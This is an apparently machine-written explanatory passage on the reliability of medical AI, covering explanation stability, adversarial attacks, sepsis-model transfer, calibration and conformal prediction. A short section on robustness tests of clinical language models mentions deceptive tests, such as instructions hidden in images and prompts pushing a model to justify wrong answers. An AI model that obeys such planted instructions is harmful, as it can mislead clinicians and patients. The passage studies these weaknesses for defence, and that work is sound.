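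Schuster and Boge therefore require an explanation method to give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for different ones. They allow exceptions to the second requirement, since two very different patients may both be at high risk because of their lactate. An edge detector meets the first requirement but not the second, because its output stays the same when the model changes. A program that showed the same map for every patient would also fail the second requirement, although it would score perfectly on every test of stability.

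Some researchers report a measure of faithfulness alongside stability. *Deep learning predicts prevalent and incident Parkinson's disease* describes a system that reads retinal photographs and explains its predictions with Guided Backpropagation. The researchers altered each image slightly 50 times and reported how much the heatmap changed. They also reported its infidelity, the average squared error in using the heatmap to predict how the output changes when the image is perturbed. Reporting both measures is sensible, but the perturbations need to be large enough to change the output noticeably. If they barely affect it, a blank heatmap, which predicts no change, will have almost no infidelity and perfect stability.

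A faithful explanation sometimes has to change even though the prediction doesn't. Suppose a hospital uses a small decision tree to estimate risk. If a patient's lactate is above 2.0, the tree checks age and gives anyone over 65 a risk of 24 per cent. Otherwise it checks breathing rate and gives anyone who is breathing fast the same 24 per cent. A 71-year-old woman who is breathing fast therefore has a risk of 24 per cent whether her lactate reads 2.0 or 2.1. But the tree uses her breathing rate at 2.0 and her age at 2.1, so an accurate explanation has to change between the two readings. The usual definition of explanation stability would count that explanation as unstable. The instability is in the tree, and smoothing the explanation would hide it from her doctor.

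Retraining raises the same difficulty. If one network relies on lactate and a retrained one relies on breathing rate, identical explanations must be wrong about at least one of them. Yet in the brain-scan study, how well explanations agreed across training runs was the best guide to clinical relevance.

These two points are compatible because they concern different questions. Researchers who want to know which parts of the brain shrink with age hope that every well-trained network will find the same answer. For them, features that appear in only one network are probably accidents of training, and the most useful explanations are those that remain the same after retraining. A doctor who wants to know why her hospital's network flagged a patient also needs to know about the features specific to that network, because they may have caused the warning.

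## What does robustness require beyond stability?

The Grad-CAM++ heatmaps withstood lower contrast but not a deliberate attack, and predictions can have the same weakness. A model fails a test of robustness in the narrow sense if a search finds even one change to the input, within a set limit, that causes a wrong prediction.

### The worst change and a typical change

Suppose a model *f* gives a patient with data *x* the correct label *y*. The model is robust for that patient, within a limit *ε*, if

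*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with max |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*,

where *δᵢ* is the change to input *i*. The inputs of an X-ray are its pixels, so no pixel may become lighter or darker by more than *ε*. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that meet this condition. An attack can only show that robust accuracy is no higher than some figure, since a better attack might find more errors.

Stability sets no such condition on the worst *δ*. Despite its title, *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) studies stability in the sense used here, because it tests networks on small medical images with natural corruptions adapted from work on everyday pictures.

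An invented example shows how much stability and robustness can differ. A logistic regression reads an X-ray of 50,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. For one patient, the model predicts a 20 per cent risk, which corresponds to a total of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 before conversion to a probability. If the brightness of every pixel then changes by 0.05, each change moves the total up or down by 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005.

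If the directions are random, as with sensor noise, most of these movements cancel. The typical net movement is 0.00005 × √50,000 ≈ 0.011, which changes the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. But someone who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so that none of the movements cancel. The total then rises by 0.00005 × 50,000 = 2.5, to 1.11, and the risk becomes 75 per cent.

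If the positive and negative weights are scattered across the image, both altered X-rays look equally grainy. The model is stable but not robust, so a hospital could test it on millions of noisy X-rays without ever seeing the failure. The chance of all 50,000 directions matching the weights at random is 1 in 2^50,000.

The effect of random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, whereas the effect of the worst change grows with the number itself. If all inputs have equal weight, the worst change has 224 times the effect of a typical random one for an image of 50,000 pixels, but only about three times the effect for ten laboratory values. Deliberate tampering therefore has much less advantage over random changes when there are few inputs.

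### Attacks on images and heart tracings

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three networks on public data, one to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in skin photographs. They then attacked each network in two ways. In the first, they designed changes to the images using the network itself. In the second, they used a separately trained network of the same type and hoped the changes would carry over. As a control, they pasted unoptimised patches from real images onto the test images. The table shows each network's accuracy.

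| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Changes designed on a separate network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Changes designed on the network itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each network had two possible labels, so guessing would have scored much higher than 0 per cent. The changes were barely visible, and the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent.

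Attacks designed on a separate network did less damage to the X-ray and skin classifiers, but they didn't require access to the target network. These attacks worked better when the two networks were of the same type. An attacker might guess the type correctly because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, most successful medical image models at the time were adapted from a handful of public networks.

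Accuracy is a misleading measure of stability in the control results. On X-rays with a real patch, accuracy stayed at 92.1 per cent while the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, close to guessing. Presumably most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung, so a network could be right about most of them without recognising the condition. The AUC for skin photographs fell to 0.48. These networks performed badly with ordinary patches as well as designed ones, so the control results don't show stability without robustness.

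In a later article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) stress that the noise in such an attack, as in the pixel example, is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. They add that researchers have fooled virtually every class of model studied, including logistic regression. Being able to read a model's weights does not protect it from attack and may help an attacker.

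Systems that classify heart tracings are also vulnerable to adversarial alterations. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used 8,528 recordings, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long, from single-lead devices of the kind found in smart watches. The task was to sort them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. The researchers kept their alterations smooth, presumably because jagged ones would stand out on a tracing. When the journal version appeared, Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the system had mistaken 74 per cent of the normal tracings tested for atrial fibrillation, compared with 1.4 per cent for two clinicians. The clinicians' result indicates that the alterations had not changed the correct diagnosis.

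Ordinary networks have not become safer since. In *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary network identified fractures on X-rays with 93.5 per cent accuracy. When each pixel could change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, its accuracy fell to zero.

Foundation models are large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) deals with two properties that would make an attack easier to repeat. A universal perturbation works on many images, and a transferable one also fools models other than the one its designer used. If many hospitals adapt the same foundation model, their versions may share the same weaknesses.

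### Defences and their cost

Developers normally train a network by adjusting its numbers *θ* to minimise the average loss *L*, which is larger the further a prediction is from the truth. In adversarial training, they first replace each training image with the most damaging version they can find within the limit:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel.

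They have to repeat the search as the network changes, which makes training much slower.

In the pixel example, changing each pixel by up to *ε* can move the total by at most *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Adversarial training would therefore shrink that sum. Suppose it produced a model that used only 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.02. Random changes of 0.05 would move this model's total by about 0.05 × 0.02 × √100 = 0.01, nearly the same as before. The worst change would move it by only 0.1, raising the risk from 20 to 21.6 per cent. The new model is therefore about as stable as the original but far more robust.

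The new model ignores the other 49,900 pixels. If those pixels held faint but real evidence of disease, it would be less accurate on untouched images. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2019 that general-purpose defences materially reduced accuracy. In 2018, one of the best defences for everyday photographs still left a network only 27.9 per cent accurate when the attacker had full access to it. This trade-off is uncomfortable for a hospital, which may miss diagnoses in untouched images in order to guard against manipulated ones.

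Najafi and colleagues found no such loss. They took five networks that other researchers had made robust on everyday photographs and retrained only the last layer to recognise fractures. These networks were 97.6 to 99.2 per cent accurate on unaltered X-rays, better than the standard network, and 69.4 to 87.0 per cent accurate under attack. But they also differed from the standard network in design, which may explain their higher accuracy instead of their robustness. The figures under attack come from a single method, and a stronger one might lower them.

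Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will withstand changes that the developers' search missed. Attackers may also use a different kind of change, such as rotating the image. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues cited an analysis that had quickly broken a series of promising defences.

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the network and returns the most common answer. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer, and suppose it is more than half. Then the answer can't change unless the image moves by at least

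*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof works because moving the image by a distance *r* only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, this reduces *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which stays above one half until *r* reaches *R*.

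With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The attack in the pixel example covers a distance of 0.05 × √50,000 = 11.2, about twenty times as far. Extending the guarantee to that distance would need a *σ* of 4.8, nearly five times the whole range from black to white, and no fracture would be visible through such noise. Developers can therefore guarantee the answer against very small changes with a modest loss of accuracy, or against larger changes with a large loss. They also have to estimate *p* from a sample, which may take thousands of runs for each X-ray, and the guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability. Even then, the answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that it won't change.

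Hospitals can also protect the image instead of the network. In both articles, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the camera or scanner compute a hash, a short code derived from the image, at the moment of capture. If anyone later alters a pixel, the code no longer matches. This doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but it requires secure storage and new software in hospitals that are slow to update theirs. It also can't detect anything done before capture. A particular camera angle alone can fool a network, and a dermatologist is free to photograph a mole from any angle.

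### Would anyone attack a medical model?

Balendran and colleagues argue that adversarial examples usually come from people who develop or test models, so they do not occur in real clinics. Han and colleagues concede that an attacker would need direct access to the heart tracings, which is unlikely in practice. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack in health care.

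The concern that people will deliberately manipulate medical AI rests on financial incentives. Samuel Finlayson told Axios (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019) that he was not worried about murderous doctors, since "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". American doctors and hospitals already shape their records to satisfy insurers' software. Some upcode, or bill for a more expensive service than they provided. Others stay within the rules. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to list the component diseases of metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity instead of billing for the syndrome itself, because insurers tended to reject claims that combined it with obesity.

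An insurer might respond by paying to remove a mole only if a classifier confirms melanoma. The dermatologist who supplies the photograph also gets paid for the operation. Sending in a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be risky, because medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could check them against earlier ones. A slightly altered photograph of the right patient would pass that check. If the dermatologist altered only photographs of borderline moles, on which experts disagree anyway, a human reviewer could hardly prove fraud.

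Insurers could gain from altering images in the opposite direction, and a drug company could gain from altering them if regulators accepted a model's readings as the outcome of a trial. Someone might even alter inputs out of kindness, as in one of the article's scenarios, where a doctor adds particular phrases to a record so that an insurer's software will approve opioids for a patient in severe pain.

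These scenarios establish a motive, but the behaviour that Finlayson and colleagues document involves billing codes, which can be changed without invisible noise. The danger probably depends on who supplies the input and who profits from the output. A hospital that runs its own model on its own scans faces less risk than an insurer that accepts images from the people it pays. Finlayson and colleagues oppose withholding vulnerable models until they are robust, because that could deny better care to millions of patients.

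### Eight concepts under one name

Most medical research on robustness does not involve an attacker. Balendran and colleagues reviewed 274 studies and extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. They sorted the concepts into eight groups.

| Concept | An example from the studies |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Blur, noise or compression in an image |
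| Missing data | Test results that nobody recorded |
| Label noise | Experts who disagree about the correct diagnosis |
| Imbalanced data | A training set in which 11% of patients died and 89% survived |
| Feature extraction and selection | Inputs that change when developers use a different subset of the data |
| Model specification and learning | Different training settings |
| External data and domain shift | Another scanner, age group or type of admission |
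| Adversarial attacks | Deliberately altered scans, heart tracings or notes |

Input perturbations were the most common concept, accounting for 142 of the 526 combinations (27 per cent), and imbalanced data was the least common, with 15 (3 per cent). Adversarial attacks appeared only with deep learning, where they made up 15 per cent of 269 combinations (about 40). Nine in ten of those involved images, and only one study attacked clinical notes.

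In the terms used here, only adversarial attacks concern robustness in the narrow sense, and external data and domain shift concern it in the wider sense. Most of the rest concerns input or training stability. The counts depend on the reviewers' search terms, which included words such as "robust", "noise" and "perturbation" but not "stability" or "reliability". The reviewers searched in March 2023, too early to find most research on language models.

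### A sepsis model in new hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in a new hospital than its developer, Epic, had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Epic, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, built the model on over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, a logistic regression whose details Epic kept private.

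*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for 6,971 hospitalisations (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67 per cent). Only 12 per cent of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

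Part of this drop came from a change in how the model was evaluated, rather than from moving to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and timed its onset by when doctors acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a doctor had intervened. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

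Epic objected to the alert threshold. Its statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* recommends a higher threshold for doctors and nurses, to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would not have changed the AUC, and the model would have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases it did miss.

Later studies of the same model elsewhere reported AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that Epic trains on each hospital's records, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis.

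Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and updated versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. This shows a failure to transfer more clearly than the 2021 result, because all four used the same formula and definition of sepsis, so the difference must come from the patients and how the hospitals treated them and recorded their data.

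The new version did better everywhere, but its results also varied. The table gives these results at the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model detects sepsis present on arrival better than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. Sepsis present on arrival was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. The analysis also excluded 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival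 and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the new version's scores in that situation.

Every site had tuned the new version to its own records, so the study doesn't show how it would perform without tuning. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Image models can fail in new hospitals because they learn to recognise the hospitals their training images came from. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites a finding that many pathology models represent the medical centre a slide came from more strongly than the biology in it. This doesn't reduce accuracy in tests at the same centres, and may even increase it if one centre treats more cancer, but a new hospital's slides lack those cues. The review also describes a compact model that was more robust than larger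 ones to changes in staining and scanners, so size alone does not solve the problem. Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra, in *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, describe how training on artificial images with randomly varied appearance can teach a network not to depend on any one scanner's style.

### Language models

A language model takes text as input, so a perturbation may be a reworded question, a missing test result or a false statement. It is harder to judge whether such a change is realistic than it is for sensor noise. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies to assess whether a practising clinician could plausibly have asked the model the questions used. They judged the questions plausible in 11 studies, implausible in 19 and mixed in 3.

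Fifteen of the 19 studies with implausible tests relied on deception, such as telling the model to explain why a wrong answer was right or hiding instructions in an image. Three used inputs that would not occur in clinical work, such as notes in which a placeholder replaced every important medical term. A real note with a gap would more likely say "unknown" or "not documented". The last study swapped the patient's sex for no clinical reason. Involving experts did not solve the problem, since only 8 of the 19 studies that involved them had plausible tests.

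Much of this reflects the distinction between stability and robustness. A colleague is unlikely to put a hidden instruction in a question, but an attacker plausibly would. Chang and colleagues accept that hospitals need both kinds of test, but they object to the current balance. There is little evidence on how models handle an incomplete history or a misremembered dose. Nearly all the studies also tested only a single exchange, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new results arrive.

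*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on eight types of scan or photograph. It altered the images with 40 kinds of perturbation, 28 of them specific to medical imaging. On question answering, the specialised medical models lost less than 20 per cent of their performance, while Google's general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash lost 54 per cent. But the general-purpose models started with higher accuracy. For example, a model that loses 54 per cent of an accuracy of 80 per cent ends at 37 per cent, and one that loses 20 per cent of an accuracy of 50 per cent ends at 40 per cent. A hospital therefore can't tell from the size of the drop which model to prefer for poor images. Google has also released much stronger models since Gemini-2.5-flash.

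The method of adaptation also had a large effect. *MedFM-Robust* compares five ways of adapting two models that outline organs and lesions. One of these, LoRA, saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original network unchanged. Perturbations reduced performance nearly twice as much after LoRA as after retraining the whole network. Two hospitals could therefore start from the same published model and end up with systems that differ considerably in how well they tolerate a bad scan.

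A model can also fail on unaltered images. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) reports critical weaknesses in vision-language models on what it calls natural adversarial images. The examples in its title are rare anatomy, so this is a distribution shift rather than an attack. A patient with one kidney can arrive at any hospital, including the one that supplied the training scans.

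## What does a confidence score measure, and when does it mislead?

Developers can't test a model on every rare anatomy and unfamiliar scanner. A confidence score would help if it dropped whenever the model was likely to be wrong, because doctors could then check those cases. But the percentage a model displays can measure several things, and some of them don't drop in those cases.

A score of "30 per cent" could be the risk of a disease, meaning that about 30 of every 100 similar patients have it, or the confidence in a diagnosis. For example, a model that chooses among eight causes of a rash may rank psoriasis first with a 30 per cent chance of being right. Psoriasis is then probably the wrong answer, even though each of the other causes is less likely.

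Neither figure shows how precisely the developers could estimate the risk. The plausible range around an estimate of 30 per cent might be 28 to 32 per cent if the training records included thousands of similar patients, or 10 to 55 per cent if they included only a handful.

### Chance and lack of knowledge in one patient

If the hospital trained five versions of its pneumonia model, each on a different sample of past patients, they might give the woman with pneumonia risks of 22, 25, 23, 26 and 24 per cent. They might instead give her risks of 4, 50, 10, 45 and 11 per cent. Both sets average 24 per cent.

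When the five risks are close together, most of the uncertainty is aleatoric (chance in the outcome). When they are far apart, much of it is epistemic (lack of data or knowledge). A standard formula separates the two:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the risk from model *i* and *p̄* is the average risk. The left side is the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, here 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. The variance among the close predictions is 0.0002, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Among the scattered ones it is 0.0376, or 21 per cent.

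What counts as chance depends on the model's inputs. If the records don't mention that the woman takes an immune-suppressing drug, the drug's effect looks like chance. Once developers add the drug as an input, the model can predict some of what looked like chance before.

Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts. Estimation uncertainty comes from the limited sample of patients, model uncertainty from the developers' choices, and applicability uncertainty from differences in how hospitals measure things and whom they treat. The five pneumonia models differ only in their samples, so the spread among them reflects only estimation uncertainty. In the ovarian tumour study described earlier, estimation uncertainty was by far the smaller part when the training sets were large.

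### Checking scores against outcomes

A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the outputs with that score are correct. If a system gives 100 diagnoses at 90 per cent confidence and 78 are right, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a calibrated system would get 90 right, give or take 3.

Now suppose the same system gives another 100 diagnoses at 60 per cent confidence, of which 66 are right. Its average confidence is 75 per cent and its overall accuracy is 72 per cent, which looks nearly perfect because the two errors partly cancel. The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by grouping the outputs into bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gaps:

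ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*n*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|,

where *nₘ* is the number of outputs in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.09.

The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average of (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², where *cᵢ* is the confidence in output *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 if that output is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the 100 diagnoses at 90 per cent, it is (78 × 0.1² + 22 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.186. If the system had stated 78 per cent instead, the score would have been 0.172, which is lower by the square of the 12-point gap. The remaining 0.172 comes from the errors, so a low Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

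The ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones needs its own measure. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests language models on the Spanish examination for trainee doctors, reports an AUC for confidence alongside the ECE. This AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A system that is right 85 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 85 per cent has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so its scores don't help doctors find the errors.

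Calibration is measured across groups of patients, so it can't guarantee a precise estimate for one patient. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes models that were trained on 456 people and had calibration curves that looked quite stable, but for some individuals the plausible risks ranged from about 0 to 100 per cent.

### Three ways to produce a score

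The easiest score to obtain is the network's own output probability. For each possible label *k*, the network calculates a number *zₖ*, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*).

If a network's raw scores for pneumonia, tuberculosis and a healthy lung are 4, 1 and 0, the softmax function gives pneumonia a probability of 94 per cent. Doubling all three scores raises it to 99.7 per cent without changing the diagnosis. Training tends to increase the scores in this way, because larger scores still reduce the loss once the network classifies its training images correctly. The network can therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate on new patients.

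Developers can correct much of this by dividing every *zₖ* by a constant, chosen using data from patients held back from training. With a constant of 2, the 94 per cent becomes 74 per cent. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the labels. The network also still can't indicate that none of the labels applies, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, even for an X-ray of a knee.

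Agreement among several trained models, such as the five pneumonia models, can also serve as a score.

The third approach is the distance score that Rojat and colleagues suggest. A simple version calculates how far each of the patient's values is from the average and adjusts for values that normally rise together. Suppose breathing rate and heart rate have a correlation of *r* = 0.8 in the training records. If *z₁* and *z₂* are the patient's distances from the two averages in standard deviations, the squared distance is

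*D*² = (*z₁*² − 2*r* *z₁z₂* + *z₂*²) / (1 − *r*²).

A patient whose heart rate and breathing rate are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a *D*² of 2.5, which is unremarkable. A patient with the same breathing rate but a heart rate 1.5 standard deviations below average has a *D*² of 22.5. If the values follow a normal distribution, only 1 per cent of patients exceed 9.2, so the software could flag the second patient even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

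A distance score measures how unfamiliar a case is, not whether the prediction is wrong. A new type of label in the corner of an X-ray may make the image look unusual without affecting the diagnosis. And if the record has no field for the woman's drug, she will look like an ordinary patient.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. The developers choose how often the set should contain the correct answer, and the method sets the cut-off for including answers to match. In a hypothetical example, a network sorts prostate biopsies into benign tissue, low-grade cancer and high-grade cancer, and the hospital wants the set to contain the correct answer 90 per cent of the time.

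1. The software runs the trained network on 99 biopsies that pathologists have already diagnosed and that played no part in training.
2. For each biopsy it calculates a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. High scores mark the cases where the network did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.83.
4. For a new biopsy, it lists every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.83, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 17 per cent.

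If the network assigns a new biopsy probabilities of 55 per cent for benign, 30 per cent for low-grade and 15 per cent for high-grade, the set contains benign and low-grade, and a pathologist would decide between them. If the probabilities were 95, 4 and 1 per cent, the set would contain only benign.

The choice of the 90th score follows from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. In general, for *n* calibration patients and an error rate *α*, the method uses the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

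The argument works even if the network is badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce large sets. Listing all three diagnoses for every patient would always include the correct one, but it would be useless. A hospital should therefore check how large the sets are as well as how often they include the correct diagnosis.

The 90 per cent is also an average over possible groups of calibration patients. With any one group of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with only one diagnosis. Suppose 60 of 100 biopsies get a single diagnosis, which is correct for 52 of them, and the sets for 38 of the other 40 include the correct diagnosis. The overall rate is 90 per cent, but only 87 per cent of the single diagnoses are correct.

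### Showing the uncertainty around a risk

Most clinical models return a single risk with no range. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that they should give a range too. CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, already does. For an invented 54-year-old, it gives a 59 per cent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 47.7 to 69.3 per cent, so the risk is high even at the lower end.

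The range can also show that an estimate is nearly useless. For the GUSTO-I model built on only 500 heart attack patients, Riley and colleagues show one patient whose estimated risk of dying is 24 per cent, with a range of about 8 to 58 per cent.

A range around a risk estimate helps the doctor decide whether to act now or gather more information first. Suppose the threshold for calling the senior doctor is 20 per cent and the estimated risk is 24 per cent. A range of 8 to 58 per cent is a reason to repeat a test, whereas a range of 22 to 26 per cent suggests that a repeat would change little. There is a reasonable case for leaving the range out when the doctor has to decide immediately, because the risk already expresses uncertainty and the best estimate is above the threshold with either range.

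Taking uncertainty into account can change the best estimate. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5 per cent. The fitted formula gave 5.1 per cent, but the average over many bootstrap versions of the model was 4.7 per cent. That average would reverse his decision, though he probably loses little by choosing either way when his risk is so close to his threshold.

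How much an uncertainty range matters depends on the patient. Suppose a model estimates a 0.5 per cent risk of prostate cancer, with a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably skip the biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because the risk could be as high as 10 per cent. Members of patient groups told Riley and colleagues that they would generally want to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. The researchers still don't recommend telling every patient, because the information can cause anxiety and some people don't want it.

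### How many similar patients?

A range of percentages is hard to explain at the bedside. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) proposed giving the number of similar patients on which a prediction is effectively based. Their formulas covered logistic regression and related models. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other models that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

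The reasoning starts with a simpler task. If a doctor observed *N* patients exactly like this one and counted how many died, the resulting estimate of the risk would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The effective sample size is the *N* that makes this equal to the variance of the model's prediction:

*N* = *p*(1 − *p*) / Var(*p̂*).

For a patient with a risk of 24 per cent and a range of 8 to 58, the standard deviation is roughly 13 percentage points. The effective sample size is then 0.1824/0.0163, or about 11 patients. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the effective sample size would be 456.

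Thomassen and colleagues fitted five kinds of model to data from 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. To estimate the variance, they used each fitted model to generate artificial outcomes for the same patients, refitted the model to those outcomes, and repeated this 200 times.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
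| Elastic net (logistic regression with shrunken weights) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| Boosted trees | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had a c-statistic of 0.82 or 0.83 and were fairly well calibrated. A hospital that compared them only on these measures would see almost no difference, although half of the forest's predictions were effectively based on four patients or fewer. The forest used the software's default settings, which made forests unstable in the bootstrap tests described earlier.

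Some of the logistic regression's effective sample sizes are larger than the whole training set, but only for patients with extremely low risks, whose predictions stay close to zero even if the weights change a lot. More generally, a logistic regression can use data from very different patients because it assumes that each input affects the risk in a fixed way. If that assumption is wrong, the effective sample size will be large even though the prediction is wrong. Thomassen and colleagues therefore define the measure on the assumption that the model is correct.

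Barreñada and colleagues suggest telling a patient that "this number is effectively based on" a certain number of people of similar age and condition. The model decides who counts as similar, so a patient might reasonably ask whether any of those people were women. They also suggest making no prediction when the effective sample size is below 10. Under that rule, the random forest would give no prediction for at least three-quarters of the GUSTO-I patients.

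### Leaving uncertain cases to doctors

A system can use its confidence score to decide which cases to handle and which to refer to a doctor. In the invented example of 200 diagnoses, referring everything below 80 per cent confidence would send the doctor 100 cases, including 34 of the system's 56 errors. The doctor would also review 66 correct diagnoses, and the other 22 errors would remain among the cases the system kept.

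Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested an AI system in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The system decided alone whether to call a woman back for more tests when its prediction was certain enough, and two radiologists read the remaining mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the researchers used 41,469 Dutch screening mammograms from 15,522 women, taken between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 had appeared between screening rounds.

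The radiologists would have read 61.9 per cent of the examinations, reducing their workload by 38.1 per cent. The hybrid method's cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 examinations and its recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for standard double reading. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) prints these rates as percentages, but 6.7 per cent of the examinations would be nearly 2,800 cancers, far more than the dataset contained.

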